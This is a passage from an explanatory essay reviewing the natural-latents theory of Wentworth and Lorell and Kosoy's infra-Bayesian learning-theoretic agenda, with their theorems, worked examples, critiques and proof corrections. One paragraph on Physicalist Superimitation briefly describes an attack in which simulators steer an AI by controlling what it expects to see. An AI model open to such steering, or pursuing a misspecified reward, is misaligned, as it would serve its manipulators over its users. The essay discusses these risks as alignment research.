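and these functions carry everything that either version reveals about M₀. To see why, suppose that two neighbouring versions are equally informative. Then any pair of versions that can occur together must give the same probabilities for M₀. Those probabilities are themselves a function of each version, and they are the quantity that the line conserves. This is why, in Wentworth's gas example, only conserved quantities such as energy survive the collisions.

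The conservation only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No single piece preserves the original length, but the average of the pieces does quite well, because each new generation has twice as many errors to average out. The total variance of the average is

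σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + … = σ²,

so after any number of generations, the average is at least as good as a single measurement of the original string.

A reader's "uncharitable summary" of the theorem was that, to predict M₀, it is enough to keep the probabilities that the latest version gives for it, and that those probabilities eventually settle down. The first half is close to a tautology, and the second half only means that information loss can't go on forever. The reader also had no idea how to find the conserved quantities in a general system. This criticism seems fair, because the theorem describes what kind of thing to look for but doesn't give a method for finding it.

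### The critiques of 2023

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's claims and theorems. Nate Soares of MIRI published a review twelve days later, which he called "half-assed" and considered less thorough than theirs. Soares had once pursued the same idea and had questioned Wentworth about it throughout a 36-hour journey. He said the theorems bore little resemblance to what Wentworth had led him to expect. He thought Chan, Lang and Jenner had had a similar experience, but he wasn't sure.

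His main target was a successor to the Telephone Theorem. Imagine a collection of variables, such as the properties of all the windows in the world. Pick one at random, redraw it according to its probability given all the others, and repeat. Let F be everything about the collection that this process never changes. Wentworth claimed that for someone who knows F, any other finite piece of information about the collection says nothing about variables far enough down the list:

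I(f(X); Xₖ, Xₖ₊₁, … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

Soares found that the theorem needs an infinite list, and he constructed a case where the answers for longer and longer finite lists did not approach the answer for the infinite list. He objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" He expected that someone could repair the theorem, but he and Wentworth had not managed to.

Soares also objected to Wentworth's use of a generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a few numbers can summarise everything relevant in a large body of data, then the data must follow one of a family of convenient distributions. Soares wanted to know when such summaries exist and why they are so common, but the theorem assumes that one exists. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said he had not been paying enough attention to it.

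Wentworth replied to the review that when they talked, his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied had been at a high point, and that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. He doubted that this fully explained their disagreement. Another reader had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two and had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative. Soares had heard the same caveats and still thought that Wentworth oversold his results.

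### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell largely answered the objection about infinity by introducing natural latents at the end of 2023. A latent variable is a quantity that is not observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions, which apply even to a world with only two parts, X₁ and X₂.

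The first condition, *mediation*, is that the latent Λ accounts for all the dependence between the parts:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

The second, *redundancy*, is that either part alone is enough to recover the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, since any small patch of the frame reveals it. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give them almost no further information about those in a distant one.

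Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent is from meeting them. The mediation error is the information the parts still share once Λ is known, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing one part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂).

Their central theorem concerns two latents. If Λ mediates between the parts, and either part is enough to recover Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. The parts can only share information through Λ, and both of them contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. The approximate version takes two lines:

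H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁).

Someone who knows Λ is therefore uncertain about Λ′ by at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. Small errors in the conditions lead to a small error in the conclusion, and the result doesn't require infinitely many variables. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell caution that "approximately determined" means only that little entropy remains, which may not guarantee a function that usually gives the right answer.

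### When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may think about them in completely different terms. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, so that someone who understood Bob's could in principle work out hers.

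Alice gets this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so the central theorem applies directly. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

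If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could help people translate between their own concepts and an AI's. It could also help scientists choose concepts that will survive a change of theory, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a special case of general relativity.

The result is neat, and at least one reader has published another proof of the central theorem using only information theory. But the guarantee requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to expect from those parts, and it requires Bob's latent to explain all the dependence between the parts. A trained neural network may satisfy none of these assumptions exactly, and its latents aren't labeled.

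A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. In a table with the values of X₁ as rows and those of X₂ as columns, the possible combinations would form separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ would be independent within each block, and the latent would be the block's label. This partly answers Soares's question about when small summaries exist. The gas example gives a reason to expect them in at least some physical systems, but no theorem shows that they are common.

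The theorem also doesn't establish the convergence claim, that many kinds of mind will in fact learn these concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit a system with limited capacity for passing information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Soares suspected that once the definition was loose enough to include windows, there would be a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind noticed would depend heavily on its design and training. When Wentworth described the core theory as "80% nailed down", a reader replied that it lacked a major piece, a proof that minds can learn efficiently from limited data by using abstractions of this kind and would do worse without them. Wentworth and Lorell's paper doesn't contain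 such a proof.

### A coin of unknown bias

The two conditions are easiest to see with a coin whose unknown bias p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped 2,000 times, where X₁ is the first thousand flips and X₂ is the second thousand.

The bias p mediates perfectly between the two halves of the flips. Someone who doesn't know p and sees 700 heads in the first half would expect about 700 in the second, but once p is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second.

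The bias is also roughly redundant. When p is near one half, the proportion of heads in a thousand flips has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.016,

so either half gives the bias to within about 0.016.

We can calculate how rough this is. Half of the flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about p. The other half adds 0.5 bits, because doubling the data divides the standard error by √2 and log₂ √2 = 0.5. With longer runs, the second half would still add half a bit, but that would be a smaller share of the total.

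No finite number of flips can determine every digit of p, so the bias itself fails the strict redundancy condition, H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0. Wentworth and Lorell instead use a coarser quantity, the median of the first thousand flips, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second thousand flips can usually guess this median, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair.

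The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to about 0.058 bits, because the first half determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct and reasonably tight. However, the median is not a natural latent, because the two halves share about 3.9 bits of information and the median can account for at most one bit of that.

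### A failed proof and its replacement

The gap between the bias and the median is related to a problem that occupied Wentworth and Lorell for much of 2025. They had been working with two versions of the redundancy condition. The strict version requires each part to fix the latent almost completely, so they call latents that meet it *deterministic*. The looser version requires only that someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other:

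I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

They call latents that meet this version *stochastic*. One reader's example is a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you can see the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. A deterministic latent for the same room would record only whether the temperature was one at which mirrors fog. This works only if fog and goose pimples depend on about the same temperature threshold.

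Stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, but their guarantees are weaker. A stochastic latent still meets the conditions if irrelevant random noise is added to it, so one agent's latent might contain noise that another cannot reproduce. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

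They announced their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, after spending most of the previous four months on it. By their proof, the deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the stochastic one's. Two weeks later they posted their paper, *Natural Latents*, and explained in the forum version that they could now use the cleaner deterministic conditions throughout without losing generality.

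Alfred Harwood and a colleague then found a mistake in a lemma that the proof relied on. The lemma was supposed to show that redrawing a latent using only one of the two parts keeps the resulting error within a fixed multiple of the original errors. Its proof used an approximation that works only when two probability distributions are nearly equal. Wentworth and Lorell had scaled both distributions down together, which shrank the absolute difference between them but left the relative difference unchanged. Harwood and his colleague found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later one in which the ratio of the new error to the original errors had no upper limit.

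Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexample and wrote that they were more than 80% sure it was a "fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". With help from a language model, they proved a narrower lemma about the redundancy conditions alone but couldn't repair the full argument. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first.

The new result seems to bound the sum of a latent's errors. One reader argued that a stronger version, which limits the mediation error separately, would be false. Suppose a stochastic latent records X₁ with a probability of 1% and otherwise records nothing. It removes 1% of the dependence between the parts and has only 1% of the redundancy error it would have if it always recorded X₁. A deterministic latent can't choose at random, so it may need a much larger redundancy error to match the stochastic latent's mediation error. The problem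 disappears if the deterministic latent's mediation error is allowed to be larger by any small fixed amount.

The proof about Alice and Bob never depended on the broken lemma, and it holds in its approximate form. The mistake did cast doubt on how often the deterministic conditions apply. The new proof would settle much of that doubt, but it is only two months old, and the previous one also looked convincing at first. The episode reflects fairly well on the programme's openness, because outsiders checked the work in enough detail to find the mistake and the authors confirmed it in public.

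### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has independently approached the same question with a theory called condensation, which starts from the problem of organising information for easy lookup. Suppose someone keeps notes on many observations and will later need to consult only some of them. Repeating a shared fact in every entry is wasteful, and so is putting everything in one long note that has to be read each time. The best arrangement puts what several observations have in common into a note filed under exactly those observations. These shared notes act as the latent variables. Eisenstat's main result is that if two people both organise their notes nearly as well as possible, their notes will roughly correspond.

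Wentworth and Lorell's conditions pick out a variable that every part contains, but often no such variable exists. Condensation also covers information that only some of the parts share, and it gives a way to score a whole set of concepts together. Two rather different ideas about what makes a concept good both lead to theorems about agreement. This is encouraging, although the ideas are not entirely independent because they come from researchers in one small community. Neither theory has yet produced a practical way to find the concepts inside a large neural network.

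### Attempts to use the theory

Wentworth had more success with his small image-generating network than with the Game of Life. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. But his goal was modest, and he later described it as being able to "move any stuff in any natural way at all".

The image editor of 2023-24 was more ambitious. He and Lorell tried to find natural latents among the internal variables of an ordinary image-generating network. If the theory was right, those variables should have matched human concepts better than the ones earlier editing tools used, and changing one should have changed a single recognisable thing in the picture. The editor got about as far as the MNIST experiment.

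The fluid mechanics project was another possible route to a product, though it had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. Programs that simulate fluids on several scales need a person to decide which summaries of small-scale behavior matter at the large scale. A program that could find those summaries automatically might be much faster at the same accuracy.

By the end of 2025 they had not reported a general algorithm for computing abstractions, the first item in the 2021 plan. One critic contrasted Wentworth's results, which were about random variables and causal diagrams, with the work of interpretability researchers who had located concepts such as "truth-telling" and "Arabic" inside real language models. Other researchers questioned Wentworth's preference for image networks over language models. One pointed out that an image is a grid of coloured dots showing a scene from a single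 angle, whereas text is already divided into concepts that people understand. Wentworth replied that he most wanted to understand the earlier step, from the physical world to concepts.

The best evidence for the hypothesis itself has come from other people's work, some of which Wentworth and Lorell cite in their paper. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Researchers have found many human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and have merged separately trained networks into one. This evidence makes convergence more plausible, but it doesn't show that minds and networks converge on natural latents.

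### What is still missing

One of the gaps listed in *The Plan − 2025 Update* directly blocks the thermometer, which is supposed to report abstractions in a standard format. The gap is that natural latents don't determine how to represent the information in a concept. For example, temperature and average molecular energy carry the same information about an ideal gas, and the two conditions for a natural latent give no reason to prefer one over the other.

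Besides the missing high-level laws, the list for the physical side has two other problems:

- *Sampling.* Someone who knows all the high-level facts about a system still can't efficiently generate a realistic example of its small-scale details. To fill in a small region, they would first need a realistic boundary for it, and nobody knows how to produce one.
- *Diagrams.* Engineers and scientists draw almost everything as boxes joined by lines, and Wentworth wants to know whether every high-level description can take this form.

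A reader suggested that the diagrams reflect the limits of human minds. No textbook has a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If the diagrams do reflect those limits, their format is weak evidence about how a more capable mind would describe the world. Another reader thought a textbook could give a less precise explanation, such as why the figure is −98 °C rather than −108 °C.

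Wentworth and Lorell expect to need singular learning theory to explain how patterns in the data end up inside a network. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, but they say it doesn't answer the core question. One commenter thought the standard theory was the wrong picture because it describes a learner that considers every possible setting, while real training moves in small local steps. The commenter roughly estimated, without working it out properly, that a solution with 1,000 parts that only work together would take around e^(1000c) steps to find, where c is a constant, but around e^(50c) if a network could learn it in useful chunks of no more than 50 parts. If the estimate is even roughly right, the concepts a network learns will depend on which ones it can build up gradually, as well as on which ones suit the world.

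Another reader of the update doubted that the concepts most important for alignment are natural. "Love", "humor" and perhaps "consciousness" may come easily to people because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different design might have little use for them. A thermometer could then measure trees and gases accurately but fail to find human values in the AI. Someone else replied that a mind more like ours would be more likely to contain these concepts, but that researchers would still need a way to point to them.

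## The learning-theoretic agenda: status reports and results

Wentworth set dates and missed several. Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 report on the learning-theoretic agenda sets none, so readers have to judge her programme mostly by its theorems. There are now quite a few, and some answer questions she posed in the report. All concern problems far simpler than aligning an AI.

### The agenda in 2018 and 2023

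In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the spirit of her programme had stayed much the same since her first statement of it in 2018, and that she still mostly stood behind its philosophy. The results and research directions were partly new, and her priorities had shifted slightly. She organised the theory around five problems with AIXI, the idealised agent that she takes as her starting point:

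- *Computation.* No computer can run AIXI. Fast learning algorithms do exist, but only for worlds much simpler than ours, in which no mistake is irreversible.
- *Guarantees.* AIXI does well on average across a vast collection of possible worlds, which doesn't ensure that it does well in the one we live in.
- *Values.* AIXI cares only about what it observes. People also care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.
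- *Privilege.* AIXI looks for simple explanations of its own inputs, whereas physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields. Those laws would become horribly complicated if someone rewrote them as rules for the colours at each point on a retina.
- *Description.* AIXI is a model of an ideal agent. It provides no way to examine a real system and work out whether it is an agent and what it wants.

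By 2023 Kosoy had at least a starting point for each problem. The most developed was infra-Bayesianism, which addresses the second problem. It is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. She and Alexander Appel published it in 2020. Both it and an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which addresses the fourth problem, were additions to the 2018 agenda. For the fifth, she had a measure of how agent-like a system is, but knew few of its properties. For the first, she had several candidate languages for describing a complicated world compactly. Around the end of 2024, in a review of her own report, she wrote that this first problem was "still very much open".

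In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic about reaching a solution and pleased with the progress per hour of work, but unsure whether the solution would come in time. She reported that no obstacle had yet cast doubt on the whole project.

### An arrival forecast but no payoff forecast

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (December 2023), Will Petillo asked Kosoy when researchers would need a solution. She called it "a little extreme" to expect AGI within ten years and thought that "multiple decades" remained before anyone would build AI that threatens human existence. If "multiple" means at least two, her forecast puts such AI no earlier than about 2043. The forecast can't be confirmed until then, but the earlier arrival of such AI would refute it.

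She gave no matching estimate for her own research, saying only that a solution in five years would be better than one in ten, and one in ten better than one in twenty. Kosoy's *AI alignment metastrategy* (2023), posted at the end of that month, gives no date either. It describes her preferred path, in which people stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory until it supports alignment proposals with high confidence. They then test the theory in cautious steps, and finally deploy an AI that protects the world from dangerous ones. She wrote that there was "a long way to go" on the theory. The 2023 status report ends with "See you all in 2028", but the footnote reads "I hope...", so it would be unfair to treat this as a deadline.

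She gave no date by which the research should succeed, so nobody can call it late. Nobody can compute a Brier score for "fairly optimistic" because it isn't a numerical probability. The claim about progress per hour can't be checked either, because she published neither the hours nor a unit of progress.

Early in 2023 she could not say whether the theory would be ready in time, and in December she expected to have multiple decades. If she held both views at once, she either thought the theory itself could take decades or was less sure of the arrival forecast than it sounds. Her preferred path's chance of success also depends partly on whether governments slow AI companies down.

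### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. It will usually come to favor the true hypothesis if that is among them, but otherwise it can become almost certain of something false.

For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or that it lands heads 20% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails would be an ordinary result, but the learner would then favour the first hypothesis by 4¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁶⁰ to 1. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is heads, expecting to gain 10 cents but actually losing 20 on average. A bookmaker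 who kept selling it tickets on whichever side it favoured would make almost $2,000 in 10,000 tosses.

The obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis that the coin is fair. An agent like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to model, has no similar remedy, especially if others are trying to predict her. If Alice models Bob exactly while Bob is modelling Alice, her model has to contain a model of herself, and the calculation never ends. Learning theorists call a situation *nonrealizable* when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Kosoy expects any realistic agent to be in this situation.

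Infra-Bayesianism changes what a hypothesis is. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H is, in the simplest case, a set of distributions, and the agent treats everything on which they differ as unknown. It then plans for the worst distribution in the set. If U is utility and π is a policy (a rule for acting in every situation), the agent chooses π to maximise

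min { E_P[U | π] : P ∈ H }.

Suppose an agent is watching a sequence of bits. It knows that every even-numbered bit is 0 but knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. H then contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0, including distributions no computer could calculate. Before each bit, the agent may bet that the bit will be 0, winning 3 points if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong.

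On the even bits the bet earns 3 points under every distribution in H, so the agent takes it. On an odd bit, a distribution that gives 0 a probability of p makes the bet worth

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2.

The worst case is p = 0, where the agent loses 2 points, so it declines the bet. A Bayesian whose only hypothesis was that the odd bits are fair coin tosses would value the bet at half a point and accept it. If the odd bits were all 1, the Bayesian would lose 2 points on each one and never learn.

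The infra-Bayesian agent pays for its caution if the odd bits all turn out to be 0, because it passes up 3 points each time. But it can also consider a stricter hypothesis, that all the bits are 0, and give this a probability of w. It then scores each policy by what the policy guarantees under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. One policy is to bet on the odd bits until one of them is 1, and then stop betting on them. Over n odd bits it earns 3n points if the stricter hypothesis holds, and under the looser one it loses 2 at worst. Its score on the odd bits is

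3nw − 2(1 − w),

which is better than the 0 for never betting whenever w > 2/(3n + 2). With 1,000 odd bits to come, a probability of 0.1% is more than enough. The agent can therefore take advantage of a precise pattern if there is one, while risking very little if there isn't.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of planning for the worst case from axioms about preferences in 1989, and Kosoy acknowledges that her way of updating beliefs is equivalent to one they had described. She and Appel put these ideas into a different mathematical form and built a theory of learning on them.

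The updating has to be unusual because the worst case for a plan depends on everything that might happen under it. An agent that ignored the possibilities it had already ruled out could find itself wanting to abandon a good plan halfway through. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the rule prevents this. Each member of a hypothesis is a distribution μ with a weight λ and a constant b, and it values an outcome function f at

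λ·E_μ[f] + b.

When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds to b the value it would have received in them. The worst case it calculates after the observation therefore agrees with the one it used to make the plan.

Kosoy also showed that infra-Bayesian agents act optimally in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle for standard theories of choice, and in others of its kind. In Newcomb's problem, a box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave behind a second box, which visibly contains a thousand. Taking both boxes always seems to add a thousand dollars, yet agents who do so usually find the first one empty. Kosoy considers this another nonrealizable problem because the predictor simulates the agent, so the agent can't simulate the predictor. In 2023 she did not see how any rival approach to nonrealizability could reproduce her optimality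 result.

Some people doubt that a rational agent should always plan for the worst case. The worst-case rule also gives no guidance when a hypothesis is too loose, because if anything might happen, every policy has the same worst case. Kosoy conjectured that certain axioms single out this rule, and she wrote that a proof would do much to settle such doubts.

### What a regret bound guarantees

Kosoy wants to prove how fast an agent learns as well as that it learns, and most theorems of this kind are *regret bounds*. In the infra-Bayesian version, V* is the best average reward per round that someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but not how the world would fill in what it leaves open. Regret is how far the agent falls short of this over T rounds:

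R(T) = T·V* − E[total reward].

A typical theorem states that R(T) is at most C√T for some constant C, whichever of the agent's hypotheses is true. The average shortfall per round is then at most C/√T. If C is 10, this bound is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The bit-betting policy does better, because its total regret never exceeds 2 points.

Such a guarantee requires at least one hypothesis to be true, though that hypothesis may leave much unspecified. The reward must also measure what people want, because otherwise an agent with no regret would be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Even if both conditions hold, the agent can meet the standard and still do badly if V* is low.

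Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, rule out the usual regret bounds. Suppose that in one world button A leads to permanent success and button B to permanent failure, and in another world the reverse is true. No agent can find out which world it is in without risking permanent failure, so no algorithm has a regret bound that covers both. In earlier work, Kosoy got around this by letting the AI hand decisions over to a human. Her proof assumed that the human never falls into a trap and sometimes takes the best action. These are strong assumptions about someone supervising a system smarter than they are.

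Bounds can also fail without traps, as in password games, where an agent types a password one bit at a time and has to start again after an error. A 40-bit password is short and quick to enter, but there are about a trillion possibilities and the agent can only try them, so no bound that grows moderately with the complexity of the world can hold. Kosoy suggested separating the structure of a world, which an agent should be able to learn, from random information like the password.

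### From slot machines to general decisions

Most of the later theorems concern bandits, a standard simplified problem. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), her master's thesis, replaces the probability distribution behind each arm with a set of distributions. She proved regret bounds that grow with √T for a broad class of such problems, and lower bounds showing that the quantities in her formulas are in some sense necessary. Her bounds are not always the best possible. In one familiar special case with D dimensions, her bound grows with D² and an earlier one grows with D, so for D = 10 hers is about ten times larger. She wrote that she had "only scratched the surface" and left open whether the algorithm can run efficiently.

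Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory. Their framework covers the linear bandits of the thesis and some reinforcement learning, in which actions do change the later situation. This brings the theory much closer to real agents, but the reinforcement learning it covers is "tabular", meaning the agent can list every possible state of its world. Appel and Kosoy don't address how long the computations would take.

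Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning, also from 2025, concerns a learner that may predict several answers at once. A prediction succeeds if one of the answers is correct and the true hypothesis allows all the others. She proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds always either stays constant, grows like √N or grows like N. She regards this as a preliminary step towards the compact language she needs for the first of her five problems. The learner doesn't act on anything, so the result is further from an alignment method than the work on bandits.

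In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, took up the question of efficient computation. Their learner stores what it knows about which outcomes can follow which arms as an ellipsoid. In the simpler of their two algorithms, it picks the arm with the best guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid, plays it n times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Such a block of rounds may cost up to n in regret, but there are only about log n of them. Every other block costs about √n, and there are at most about T/n of those. Without the logarithms, the total is roughly

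n + (T/n)·√n = n + T/√n.

Setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3). The second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, this means a regret of about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors. The authors credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working from their notes.

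The efficient algorithm works only when the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that the problem is NP-hard, and so almost certainly has no fast algorithm, if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) or if the arms form a more general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also give an example where the best arm is easy to find if the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

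These negative results are a warning for the wider agenda, since the real world is unlikely to be shaped like a ball. But they may matter less than they seem to, because NP-hardness is about the worst case. Kosoy told Petillo that neural networks often succeed on real problems even though similar theorems show that learning is infeasible in general. She suspects that the world has some simple property that makes it learnable, but nobody has been able to describe it.

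All the bandit results also assume that the learner knows the reward function. An alignment protocol would have to specify how the AI learns what people value, which is a separate part of the agenda. Kosoy and Pathak describe their paper as "a small step".

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test where parts of the environment had no known probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard agents. An agent designed for the worst case would be expected to do this, so the test mainly confirms that the mathematics can run as software. The agent also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem.

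The 2023 report has no dates, but outsiders can check progress against its numbered research directions. It proposed four ways to follow up the bandit work, and researchers have since made progress on at least two, the extension to reinforcement learning and the study of computing time. The work on computing time took more than three years to appear. Kosoy also conjectured in the report that an ideal agent's behaviour almost uniquely determines its goals. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. This looks like steady progress for a small group, but only on the foundations, which were the first stage of her plan.

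### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy does have a proposal for what the finished theory would be used for. She calls it Physicalist Superimitation, and in 2023 it was still informal. *Superimitation* means taking another agent's way of behaving and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. The AI would learn what its user wants from how the user acts and then do better, with more computing power than the user has. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would:

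1. Find all the agents in that universe.
2. Identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there are several candidates or none.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the corresponding user's utility function in each one.

The first step combines infra-Bayesian physicalism, which is supposed to specify which computations a universe is running, with Kosoy's measure of agency. Any behaviour is optimal for a goal like "do exactly this", so the measure penalises goals that take as long to describe as the behaviour they explain. To identify the user, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who can see its output while it watches them. No other agent would have such a short loop of cause and effect with the AI.

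Several parts of this depend on unproved assumptions. One is that the AI could infer a person's goals accurately enough to be useful. A perfectly rational agent's goals would be the easiest to infer, but nobody could improve on how it pursued them. Real people leave more room for improvement, but their goals are harder to infer. Kosoy's plan relies on extra computing power to make up for errors in the inference, but has no theorem about how large those errors would be.

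Another assumption concerns what the AI believes. An AI that gives its own point of view a special place in the universe might come to believe it is in a simulation. The simulation's makers could then steer the AI by controlling what it expects to see. Kosoy formulated the privilege problem while thinking about an attack of this kind that Christiano had described. Her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. If the conjecture holds and the user also reasons like a physicalist agent, the AI should not believe it is in a simulation when the user would reject that idea. The conjecture is informal, and Kosoy is unsure whether people are physicalist agents.

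Physicalism also had an awkward restriction, the monotonicity principle. An agent that obeys it can't count the running of a computation as bad, so, for example, it could not share a user's wish that nobody simulate a suffering mind. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest issue with the framework. By the time of her review, around the end of 2024, she had proposed a solution in a short post.

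Her case for the agenda does not depend on this protocol, and she expects the theory to be useful for analysing other people's proposals too. But under her plan, much work would remain after the foundations were finished. The protocol would have to progress from an informal model to a rigorous toy model, and then to one that somebody could implement in at least a utopian scenario. She gives the example of a world where all capabilities research stops and people have 100 years to get the AI running. Even then, they would need a good deal of engineering and answers from fields outside computer science.

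### Recruiting and training researchers

Because so much was left to do, Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she would put considerable effort into finding more researchers, and hoped to accelerate progress "by a significant factor". She had already organised a $50,000 prize, mainly to hire people who could work with little guidance. ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, announced the prize in 2022 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by 1 October 2023. Eligible topics included the mathematics of measuring intelligence, formal models of value learning, and infra-Bayesian logic. Judges would give each of three finalists a score out of 16, and the winner would need at least 12 points.

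The announcement included a promise to name any winner publicly. In a review of the agenda more than a year after the deadline, Kosoy listed new work by several people but didn't mention a winner or anyone hired through the prize, so the outcome is unclear.

Mentoring is better documented. Kosoy has supervised scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and recorded a lecture series for them. She sought participants for her own mentorship programme in February 2025 and for another at PIBBSS, a research organisation that runs fellowships, in January 2026. Two of her MATS scholars had published results by the end of 2024. Hanna Gabor developed infra-Bayesian haggling, an account of how several agents might reach agreement, which Kosoy then considered the most promising direction for multi-agent problems. Ali Cataltepe found a way to account for computing time in one of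 Kosoy's candidate languages. Other scholars had written a draft on a different language, which she hoped they would finish in 2025.

The agenda's funding and institutional support have also grown. In 2023 Kosoy was an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. By October 2026 she was affiliated with the Technion, a university in Haifa, and with the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Pathak also works. ARIA, a British government research agency, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded their paper.

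The agenda is still difficult for newcomers to learn. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) recommends parts of about fifteen textbooks, on subjects from category theory to bandit algorithms, as well as the agenda's own papers. Someone who wanted an easier route once offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. According to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, no entry did exactly that, but the organiser paid 75% of the money for a non-technical introduction by David Matolcsi that came close. Kosoy wrote around the end of 2024 that a shortage of competent researchers was still the bottleneck.

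### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

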